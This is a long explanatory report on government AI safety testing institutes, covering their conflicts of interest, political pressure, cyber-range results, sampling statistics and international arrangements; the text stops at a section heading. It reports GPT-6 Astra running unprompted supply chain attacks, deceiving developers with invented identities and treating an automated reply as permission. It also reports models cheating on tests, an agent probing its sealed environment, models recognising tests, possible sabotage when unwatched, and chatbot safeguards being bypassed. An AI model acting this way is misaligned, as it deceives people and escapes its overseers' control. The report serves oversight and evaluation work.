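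Testers who used to work at AI companies know where a model's weaknesses are likely to be and which questions a company would prefer to avoid. But they may be too lenient with a former employer, or with a company they hope to work for next. Even an honest tester may find an explanation more convincing when it comes from an old friend. Someone who left a company after a quarrel may be too harsh.

There is little evidence so far that this has distorted British results. According to The New York Times, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This suggests that staff look hard for problems, though they may still have described some of them too gently.

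In 2023 the task force said its appointees would follow the science department's normal conflict-of-interest policy and, when they left, the standard business appointment rules. The appointment rules can make departing officials wait before they take a related job, or bar them from lobbying former colleagues. Both policies are sensible, but general rules for civil servants don't cover everything that can go wrong in a model test.

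Suppose a researcher joins the institute from the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model. Developers often pay staff partly in shares, and a bad test result could make hers worth less, so she should declare any she owns and sell them. For her first year she could explain to colleagues how such models work but leave the judgement on Kestrel to someone else. While she is testing any company's model, she should not discuss a job there. If the company approaches her about one, she should report it and leave the test.

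A long ban on testers returning to AI developers would be harder to justify. A 12-month wait after a 24-month appointment would last half as long as the job, in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly. Many good candidates would refuse those terms. A shorter wait, a public record of who has moved where, and a ban on former testers handling their new employer's dealings with the institute would address most of the problem while putting off fewer candidates. Former testers who go to work on a developer's safeguards also do some good.

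Company money raises a similar problem. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems act as intended. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the project's backers, along with charities and public bodies. The project had £27 million available in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new government laboratory for biosecurity.

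Neither gift pays for tests of the donors' models, and taxpayers fund the institute's core budget. But an official negotiating a company's next gift has a reason to avoid a dispute with that company over a test. The government should refuse all company money for evaluations, publish what each company gives to other projects, and keep the people who raise the money separate from those who write the test reports.

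### Governments that want a particular answer

Politicians can want a model to pass because they have promised growth or because its success reflects well on their country, or to fail because they have quarrelled with its developer. American officials have had reasons for both. The Hindustan Times reports that Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and that his Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff, has the task of keeping America in the lead. The Pentagon is in a long legal fight with Anthropic. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but outsiders cannot check while the centre publishes nothing.

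The British institute isn't free of politics either. It is a directorate of a government department, so ministers control its budget and remit. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that ministers changed the institute's focus from safety to security in February 2025 and announced a deal with Anthropic on public services at about the same time. Meyer treats the two decisions as separate, but the government was now both Anthropic's partner and the tester of its models.

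In practice, UK AISI's staff seem to have considerable freedom. They published an account of their own failed experiment in July 2026, and de Zoete and Burnikell publicly warned the Prime Minister about companies' internal models. But this freedom depends on ministers tolerating it.

Rules on money and appointments can make testers' independence more secure. A budget that runs for several years, like the British plan to 2029/30, makes it harder to punish testers for one unwelcome report, although a later government can change the plan. A director with a fixed term who could be dismissed only for stated reasons would be more secure than the American director who lasted a few days. A written reporting line would establish who may see a draft and who may ask for changes. If Congress or Parliament put these rules into law, a minister could not quietly drop them.

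A publication rule would probably do the most good, because it works against pressure from both companies and politicians. Before a test starts, the institute would commit to a publication date and to the categories of information it might withhold, such as details of an attack. Officials who wanted to remove anything else would have to justify it in writing to an outside reviewer. Private evaluators could compare the published result with their own to check whether the institute had been too kind to Kestrel or too harsh on it. The rule would have to apply to every developer, because otherwise officials could publish embarrassing results only for companies they disliked.

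None of these rules would protect Britain from pressure by another government. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI, and access resumed 17 days later, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. When access resumed, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology can't assume any such outcome is permanent. An institute in that position may hesitate to publish a finding that would anger the US government, even if its own ministers would welcome publication.

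## What the tests have found and how much a result proves

Most of the government results published since the summer of 2026 are British, because CAISI stopped publishing its own work in June. One exception is a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which UK AISI published in July. It found that the model did worse than the leading American models on cyber tasks.

### Early results

The joint American and British tests of late 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. AISI published the findings on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and those on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both tests took place before release, but it isn't publicly known whether either developer changed anything as a result.

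A year later, the UK government summarised two years of the institute's testing. Models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Staff had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The institute had been helping companies strengthen their safeguards, so its findings probably contributed to this increase.

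CAISI can point to a more specific repair. In July 2025 its staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a customer's behalf, and found two security flaws that nobody had reported before. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but with more work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have given an outsider control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits such work with security improvements. CAISI had seen the product early but attacked the released version, so customers were already using it when the staff found the flaws.

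### Simulated attacks on company networks

UK AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In one of them, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps, from looking around a company's network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

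The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so the failure is only weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Only selected partners had access to Mythos Preview at the time, so this was a test before public release. There is no public sign that the result changed the model or the restrictions on it.

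In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The institute had warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It responded with Zero Energy, the harder network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every completed run. Staff spent five months on it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Staff told the models to take control of the Windows systems in the network's research division and gave them no other guidance. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had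 predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

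Staff tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, a few days before OpenAI put it on sale, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI has not linked the tighter safeguards on the public version to the British result. The effect outside the company is clearer. The NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. TRT Haber reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, saw the findings before he said on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control.

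### Attacks that nobody asked for

The cyber ranges measure what a model can do when a tester tells it to attack. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out a supply chain attack without being told to. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Staff gave the model a security task in a simulation where it could also reach software outside the task's scope.

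GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. During its attacks, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after staff rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

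Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the results afterwards. It switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block this sort of activity for the test, so customers would have used a better protected model. There is no public evidence that OpenAI changed the model because of the test.

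OpenAI had run its own test of whether its models stay within their permitted targets, using what it had learned from the Hugging Face break-in. It gave difficult or impossible tasks to versions of the models without the public versions' safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%, the reverse of the British ranking.

Both results can be correct, because the models faced different situations. A developer can train a model to avoid known failures, but the model may still misbehave in a situation that looks different. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra may well be safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in routine programming but more dangerous in the situation UK AISI built.

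The institute thinks records of past incidents help testers find failures like these. It can draw on an incident of its own from July, in which Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions described in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But past incidents don't help much with kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and the institute calls finding those an urgent and open problem.

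### Covert tests of released chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested four chatbots that the public was already using: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators didn't tell the companies. They used two of the chatbots to plan a mass-casualty bombing and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid.

All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk. The GAO published its report on 18 November and withheld its methods.

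Experts found the chatbots' attack plans largely viable, though they contained mistakes. In one case a chatbot put roads in the wrong place, and in another it overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

The companies told the GAO that they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring or were still doing so. OpenAI also took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and gave them to the newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this result. Senator Hassan, who requested the audit, plans to hold hearings.

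Unlike the British tests with safeguards off, the GAO's tests showed that the safeguards in products on sale failed, which matters more to anyone worried about what people are using now. But they did not measure how much the chatbots helped. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an internet search. OpenAI complained that the GAO's report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had found elsewhere. A controlled comparison, known as an uplift study, would have answered both objections. The GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

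### What ten runs can show

The GAO tested each chatbot once, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for the results to be statistically significant. UK AISI's samples are larger but still small.

Sample size matters because a model's output is partly random, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Its true success rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if the tester could repeat the task indefinitely. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of that rate.

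Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives only a rough estimate of its true success rate. The 95% range is about 7% to 65%, and it excludes rates that would make this result very unlikely. If the true rate were 65%, the model would succeed three times or fewer in only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts. If the true rate were 7%, it would succeed three times or more about equally rarely.

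| Model | Range | Successes | True success rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | About 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | About 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | About 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | At least about 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | At least about 78% |

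The two versions of Mythos Preview have widely overlapping ranges on The Last Ones. If they were equally good, luck alone would split their nine successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 more than a third of the time. The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better. Its three completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, are stronger evidence.

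A small difference in scores means little. For example, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in the April results, given in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 in the May results. Counting the steps a model completes helps, because an attempt that fails at step 30 then scores higher than one that fails at step 3. The AI Security Institute recommended this kind of partial credit in 2024 so that testers could see how close a model came to succeeding.

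Small samples are most misleading when nothing goes wrong. Suppose Kestrel, the imaginary model, does ten tasks and never attacks anything it shouldn't. A model that misbehaves 26% of the time would still get through ten tasks cleanly about once in 20 tries (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). So ten clean runs still allow a true misbehavior rate of up to about 26%.

A hundred clean runs bring the limit down to about 3%. For a long series of clean runs, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so the tester would need about 3,000 clean runs to show that Kestrel misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs. Those would cost about $500,000 at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

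The September test seems to be stronger evidence than the cyber range results. Its percentages match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If each model had 48 runs, the true rate would be about 17% to 44% for GPT-6 Astra and 1% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Astra very probably attacks more often. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but over 48 runs that would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 6%, which is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's result.

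For some purposes a rough estimate is enough. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, and even a true success rate of 7% gives slightly better than an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But customers who leave an agent to work alone need it to behave every time. If Kestrel misbehaved in 3% of tasks, it would misbehave 30,000 times in a million tasks.

These calculations apply only to the situations tested. Twelve successes on Zero Energy are all attacks on the same network, and more runs would not show how the model would do on a different one. In 2024 the AI Security Institute found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, so a poor score in one area did not show that a model was harmless in the others. When the institute's specialists worked with a model by hand, they usually tried each scenario only once.

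A single test can prove that something is possible. The GAO's results show that determined people could get past the safeguards on all four chatbots. They can't show which chatbot was safest, because one success in one attempt rules out only true success rates below about 5%.

### The least a model can do

UK AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). One reason is that testers have limited budgets. On The Last Ones, staff stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. The institute has since found that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models seem to be advancing. Better software tools or a human guiding the model could raise the scores too.

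But the floor applies to the model's skill under test conditions, and a real company may be harder to attack. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder. Staff had turned off a Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The set-up error also helped the models. Mathur reports that the next version will test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

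Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. His reading of the test seems fair.

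Some sceptics think the danger is exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of attacks, which also depend on criminals' plans, the model's safeguards and the victims' defences. But it casts little doubt on the measurement itself, since a model can have an ability that nobody has yet used for serious harm.

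Test scores can also be too high. When GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a published test of hacking skill, OpenAI worried that the test material had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. UK AISI reported in July that every model it tested sometimes cheated on the cyber tests by trying to reach its goal through forbidden or out-of-scope means. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A score is a reliable minimum only if the tester has ruled out both cheating and earlier exposure to the test material.

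### A different model under the same name

A test result applies to the version that staff tested, and the product's name may stay the same when the model changes. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) notes that the newer Mythos Preview arrived about a month after the first. A bank that read the April report might have concluded that the model could not get through Cooling Tower, but by mid-May a model with the same name had done it three times.

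If OpenAI only tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards before the launch, the Zero Energy result probably still applies to the underlying model, because staff got it with the safeguards turned off. Further training would put that result in doubt. Testers should therefore publish an exact version label, and developers should say whether the public version matches it.

### Models that recognise a test

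A model may behave differently in a test than in real work if it detects that it is being tested. UK AISI called this the main limitation of its September results. GPT-6 Astra might have attacked more readily because it treated the targets as fake, or less readily because it responded to signs that it was being watched. From its transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute concluded only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

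Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026 the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite the staff's initial precautions, OpenClaw worked out the institute's name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can discover this much could probably also tell that it was being tested.

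In another study, the institute examined whether four models would sabotage safety research if a developer used them as coding assistants. It found no confirmed case. But two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell a test from real use when staff asked them to. A model that sabotages research only when it isn't being tested could have produced the same result. The study doesn't show that these models behave this way, but it can't rule it out.

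A model that recognizes a test could also spoil a capability test by deliberately doing badly so that people think it harmless. The institute listed this as a future concern in 2024 and has since tried ten methods of detecting it. Testers can also make tasks more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them as tests. OpenAI's simulation used tasks from its own staff's work, which should be harder to distinguish from real use than tasks set in an invented company. OpenAI still lists recognition as a limitation of its results.

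### False reassurance

These weaknesses support the criticism that a passed test does harm by making people less careful. Fable 5 launched after weeks of outside testing, yet three days later the US government acted on a bypass. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave government institutes their models to test, but GAO investigators still got usable plans from ChatGPT and Claude. A customer who knew only that governments test these companies' models could easily have expected better protection.

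But people might feel even safer without government tests. OpenAI's own test of GPT-6 Astra showed a failure rate of 0%, while UK AISI tried a different situation and found a serious problem. CAISI also found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. Failures like these are solid evidence even from a small sample, because the tester has seen them happen. A clean result is much weaker evidence, since it depends on how hard the testers looked and whether the model behaved normally during the test.

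It is harder to show that the findings led to repairs. OpenAI reports improvements after CAISI's work, and universal jailbreaks now take longer to find, which suggests that safeguards have become stronger. But no change to Mythos Preview or the two Astra models, which had the most alarming results of 2026, has been publicly traced to the British tests. Warning defenders is still useful, because they can repair their own systems whatever the developer does.

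Critics are right that people may be falsely reassured by a passed test, but that does not justify giving up the tests. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that the science was too young to certify that a system is safe. It could make misreading less likely by stating the limits of a clean result alongside the result. For Kestrel, it might report that staff watched a named version for three weeks, that the model attacked nothing out of scope in 100 runs, that the true rate of such attacks could still be up to 3%, and that in 12 runs the model wrote that it might be in a test. A hospital manager who read that would know to keep watching the model.

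The institute could also check how well its testers find flaws. Before the team tests Kestrel, a colleague could secretly train a flaw into a copy of an older model and see whether the team finds it. If the team misses it, a clean result for Kestrel would not be good evidence that Kestrel has no flaws.

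## Why states chose national institutes over a shared body

Governments have mostly set up their own testers, which compare methods and sometimes share findings. Testing each model once and telling everyone the result would seem sensible, since a model that can break into a hospital network in Ohio can probably do the same in Leeds or Nairobi.

### Four possible arrangements

The most ambitious arrangement is an international tester that several states would jointly own and fund. Its staff would examine new models for all of them, probably under a treaty. The Tony Blair Institute wanted its Sentinel laboratory to grow into something like this.

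A national tester can also serve other countries. One state hires the staff and sets the budget, and the others rely on its results. Some British officials reportedly hoped for this arrangement in 2023. The arrangement needs no treaty, but the other countries have no say in what the tester examines, and the host state can cut the tester's funding or stop it from publishing.

In a network, each state keeps its own institute. The members agree on methods, divide some of the work and exchange findings, but none has to accept another's result.

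The members of a scientific panel read the available research and report on what it establishes. They can advise governments about AI in general, but they do no testing, so they can't examine a particular model before its release.

Suppose again that Kestrel, the imaginary model, can break into hospital networks.

| Arrangement | Who tests Kestrel | Who learns of the danger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
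| International tester | Its own staff, for all members | All members at about the same time | It needs the consent of the state where the developer is based |
| National tester serving others | The host state's staff | The host, then whoever it chooses to tell | Other countries depend on the host's goodwill |
| Network of institutes | Any institute that gets access | Institutes with access, then those they share with | Members repeat each other's work, and some get no access |
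| Scientific panel | Nobody | Everyone, if somebody else publishes the finding | The report comes too late to affect the release |

### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

People who want an international tester often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. OpenAI's leaders did so in May 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of the idea a few weeks later.

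A state that accepts the IAEA's inspections tells the agency how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors visit, take measurements and compare them with what the state declared. If the figures don't match and the state can't explain why, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency does not decide whether a state may open a reactor.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an encouraging precedent in one respect, since countries that deeply distrust each other have accepted its inspectors. But those inspectors measure physical material, and the agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. No such figure exists for a model's ability to attack a network, and a thief can copy model weights without removing anything. Computer chips are easier to count, so an AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA would probably track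 chips and large training runs. That could be useful, but another body would still have to test the models.

The nuclear rules also treat states unequally. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept the inspections that other members do, although they have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. An AI treaty with the same exemption would not require inspections in the United States and China, where developers build nearly all frontier models.

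The nuclear system also took about sixteen years to build, whereas an AI model can be obsolete in two. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, it began work in 1957, and the treaty behind most of its inspections came into force in 1970.

States without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. A similar bargain could offer states access to the best AI models, but they would have to believe that the access would last. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models that applied to allies as well as rivals. The University of Surrey describes the episode as unprecedented.

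### The comparison with the climate panel

In his speech of 26 October 2023, Sunak proposed an expert panel to report on the state of AI science, and named a different model for it, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's scientists review published studies rather than doing new research for it. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes the conclusions hard for them to disown later.

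The result was the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). Governments don't approve its text line by line, so the experts can work faster than the IPCC and with less political interference. The UN General Assembly set up a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

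Climate scientists in different countries can check each other's temperature records, but much of the important evidence about a frontier model belongs to its developer, and a panel that relies on published research may never see it. For example, a main finding of the 2026 report was that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The panel could report this only because others had run the tests and disclosed the results.

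Timing is the other difficulty. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, two months before Anthropic gave its first partners Mythos. IPCC reports come out every five to seven years, longer than governments have been testing frontier models. Even with a yearly report, a hospital can't know what a model due next month will be able to do. Such a report can still help governments agree on the size of a problem, which they need to do before they negotiate. Guterres similarly argued at a summit in India that February that science should inform AI governance but that "humans must decide", according to Voice&Data's *UN chief calls for science-based global AI governance* (2026).

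### Why governments wanted their own testers

Clifford had ruled out a single new international institution before Bletchley. Officials have publicly given only some of their reasons for preferring national bodies, and outsiders have to infer the rest.

The first reason is secrecy. British ministers said that national security tests need knowledge only governments hold. It is reasonable to infer that allies would refuse to pool this knowledge, though the ministers did not say so. A list of the steps at which people usually fail to make a nerve agent would help a weapons programme as much as a tester. If ten countries staffed an international laboratory, each would have to trust the other nine to vet their people properly.

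Yet the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together. A shared body could also let each member run its own secret questions and report only the scores. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep weapons-related tests within a small group of close allies, but it hardly applies to a test of whether an agent lies to its user.

Officials were more explicit about legal authority. In the Bletchley statement on safety testing, governments accepted a role in testing models developed in their own countries, under their own laws. An international body cannot fine a company in California unless American law allows it. But the British and American institutes cannot compel developers to take part either, so for now their legal advantage over an international body is mostly theoretical.

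This reason did not stop the European Union's 27 members from creating a shared tester. They gave the European Commission the power to evaluate models and fine developers, which gives it stronger legal powers than any national institute in London or Washington. They could do this because they already had a common parliament and court, which most other groups of countries lack.

The reason American officials have stated most plainly is that they want to write their own standards. Raimondo told the Bletchley summit that nations would compete. When the Trump administration renamed her institute in June 2025, it told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In September 2026 Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Associated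 Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the White House promised "continued U.S. leadership" when asked about CAISI's independence.

Countries can use the same test but set different pass marks. If Kestrel breaks into a simulated hospital in 30% of attempts, Japan could restrict the model and Canada could allow it based on the same result. But governments also disagree about what to test, and China's interest in political content is the clearest example. A shared body would have to resolve those disagreements before it could start testing.

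Speed mattered a great deal to British ministers in 2023, and they had an institute less than five months after Hogarth took over the task force. An international body would almost certainly have taken too long, though ministers did not say so publicly. Speed is a weaker reason now, because governments have had three years to build something together. CAISI's lost directors and halted publications also suggest that a national body set up quickly can fall apart just as fast.

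Distrust between rivals is one reason, and officials have partly stated it. Dowden wanted testing capacity in "liberal, democratic countries", and China did not attend the testing session at Bletchley. American officials would worry that a Chinese colleague in a shared laboratory might learn how to attack American networks, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about American colleagues. This distrust explains why China and the United States do not share a tester, but not why Britain, the United States and Japan each have their own.

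| Reason | Stated or inferred | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Secret knowledge | Officials stated that the tests need it; that allies won't pool it is an inference | Well for weapons and some cyber tests, poorly for the rest |
| Legal authority at home | Stated in the Bletchley text | Well in principle, but Britain and the US have not used it to require tests |
| Control over standards | Stated, most openly by American officials | Well for decisions about release, less well for measurement |
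| Speed | Officials stated the urgency; that a shared body would be too slow is an inference | Well in 2023, less well now |
| Distrust between rivals | Partly stated | Explains China's absence but not the separate institutes of allies |

States probably set up national institutes in 2023 mainly because doing so was faster than creating a shared body. Since then, standards have been a bigger reason than speed for keeping them, because a government that rejects common rules has little reason to pay for a common tester.

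### What a shared body would do better

Separate testing wastes effort. If ten institutes each spent 30 days on Kestrel, they would use 300 model-days instead of the 30 that one institute would use. The developer's staff would answer the same questions about the set-up ten times. Ten organisations would also have access to a version of Kestrel without safeguards, and any of them could have an accident with it.

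Some repetition is useful, though, because a second tester may catch what the first one missed, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. If a single international body did all the testing, every member would miss whatever it missed. Two or three independent tests of an important model are worth paying for, but a tenth would probably add little.

A shared body would also give a voice to countries that have no frontier developers. A model can harm their citizens even if few of them use it. On 23 September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June 2026 and gained access to files, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Australia has its own institute, but many poorer countries have no testers and no agreement with anyone who has them, so they may hear of a danger only when it becomes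 public. They may also need different tests, since a safeguard that works in English can fail in Swahili.

Singapore has tried to gain influence by contributing expertise. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in February 2026 that "as a small state" it had to keep investing in the science that makes AI trustworthy. This approach is realistic for a rich country with good universities, but less so for most of the countries that lack influence.

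The argument about lax states is more theoretical. If Britain required a month of testing and another country required none, a developer could move there and launch a month earlier. Common rules would remove that advantage, but only if the laxest country accepted them. The leading developers can't easily leave the United States, where most of their staff, investors and computers are. A refusal by the United States would therefore do the most damage, followed by a refusal by China, and neither country seems close to accepting an international tester.

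A more modest international body could audit the national institutes rather than test models itself. The UN's aviation agency does roughly this, auditing how well governments supervise their airlines. An AI equivalent could check whether an institute kept its tests sealed off from the internet, ran enough trials and published what it had promised, without needing to see secret test questions about weapons. It could not force a state to improve, but a published audit might embarrass one that had let its institute decline.

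### From a memorandum to a network

Governments began with an agreement between two countries. On 1 April 2024 Donelan and Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding in which the British and American institutes agreed to align their scientific methods, exchange staff and run at least one joint test of a publicly available model. The institutes soon tested unreleased models together as well. But no company was a party to the memorandum, so it could not guarantee that a developer would give its models to both institutes.

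At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes launched the wider network in San Francisco six months later. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. Some members had no institute and took part through other government offices. The mission statement described the members as technical organisations, and the network does not oblige members to accept each other's results.

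The network's first joint exercises served more as practice than as inspections. In the first, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could already download. They looked at its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts when answering from a given text. Singapore led a second exercise in 2025, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages. A third, later that year, tested agents and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

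The exercises were meant mainly to improve the tests. If Singapore and Canada give the same model the same task and get different scores, one of them may have used a different prompt, a weaker set of tools or a more lenient grader. Institutes have to find and remove such differences before they can rely on each other's work. This is useful preparation for dividing up the testing of unreleased models, but the network has not publicly divided up that work.

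In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out the omission. The UK government attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. The Trump administration probably found it easier to stay in a network devoted to measurement than in one devoted to safety, although officials did not give this as the reason for the change.

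The network's purpose changed less than its new name suggests, because its members had worked mostly on methods from the start. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has refocused on strengthening the science behind evaluation. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, 20 months after the launch in San Francisco, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* accompanies a document on best practice. This pace is respectable for a group of ten with no staff of its own, but it is far too slow to deal with an individual model.

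Closer cooperation has been between pairs of countries. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described voluntary work with the British and American institutes on the companies' safeguards. So the partnership between the institutes had survived a change of government in both countries. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings. Such agreements work well as long as both governments support them.

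### The September 2026 dispute over first access

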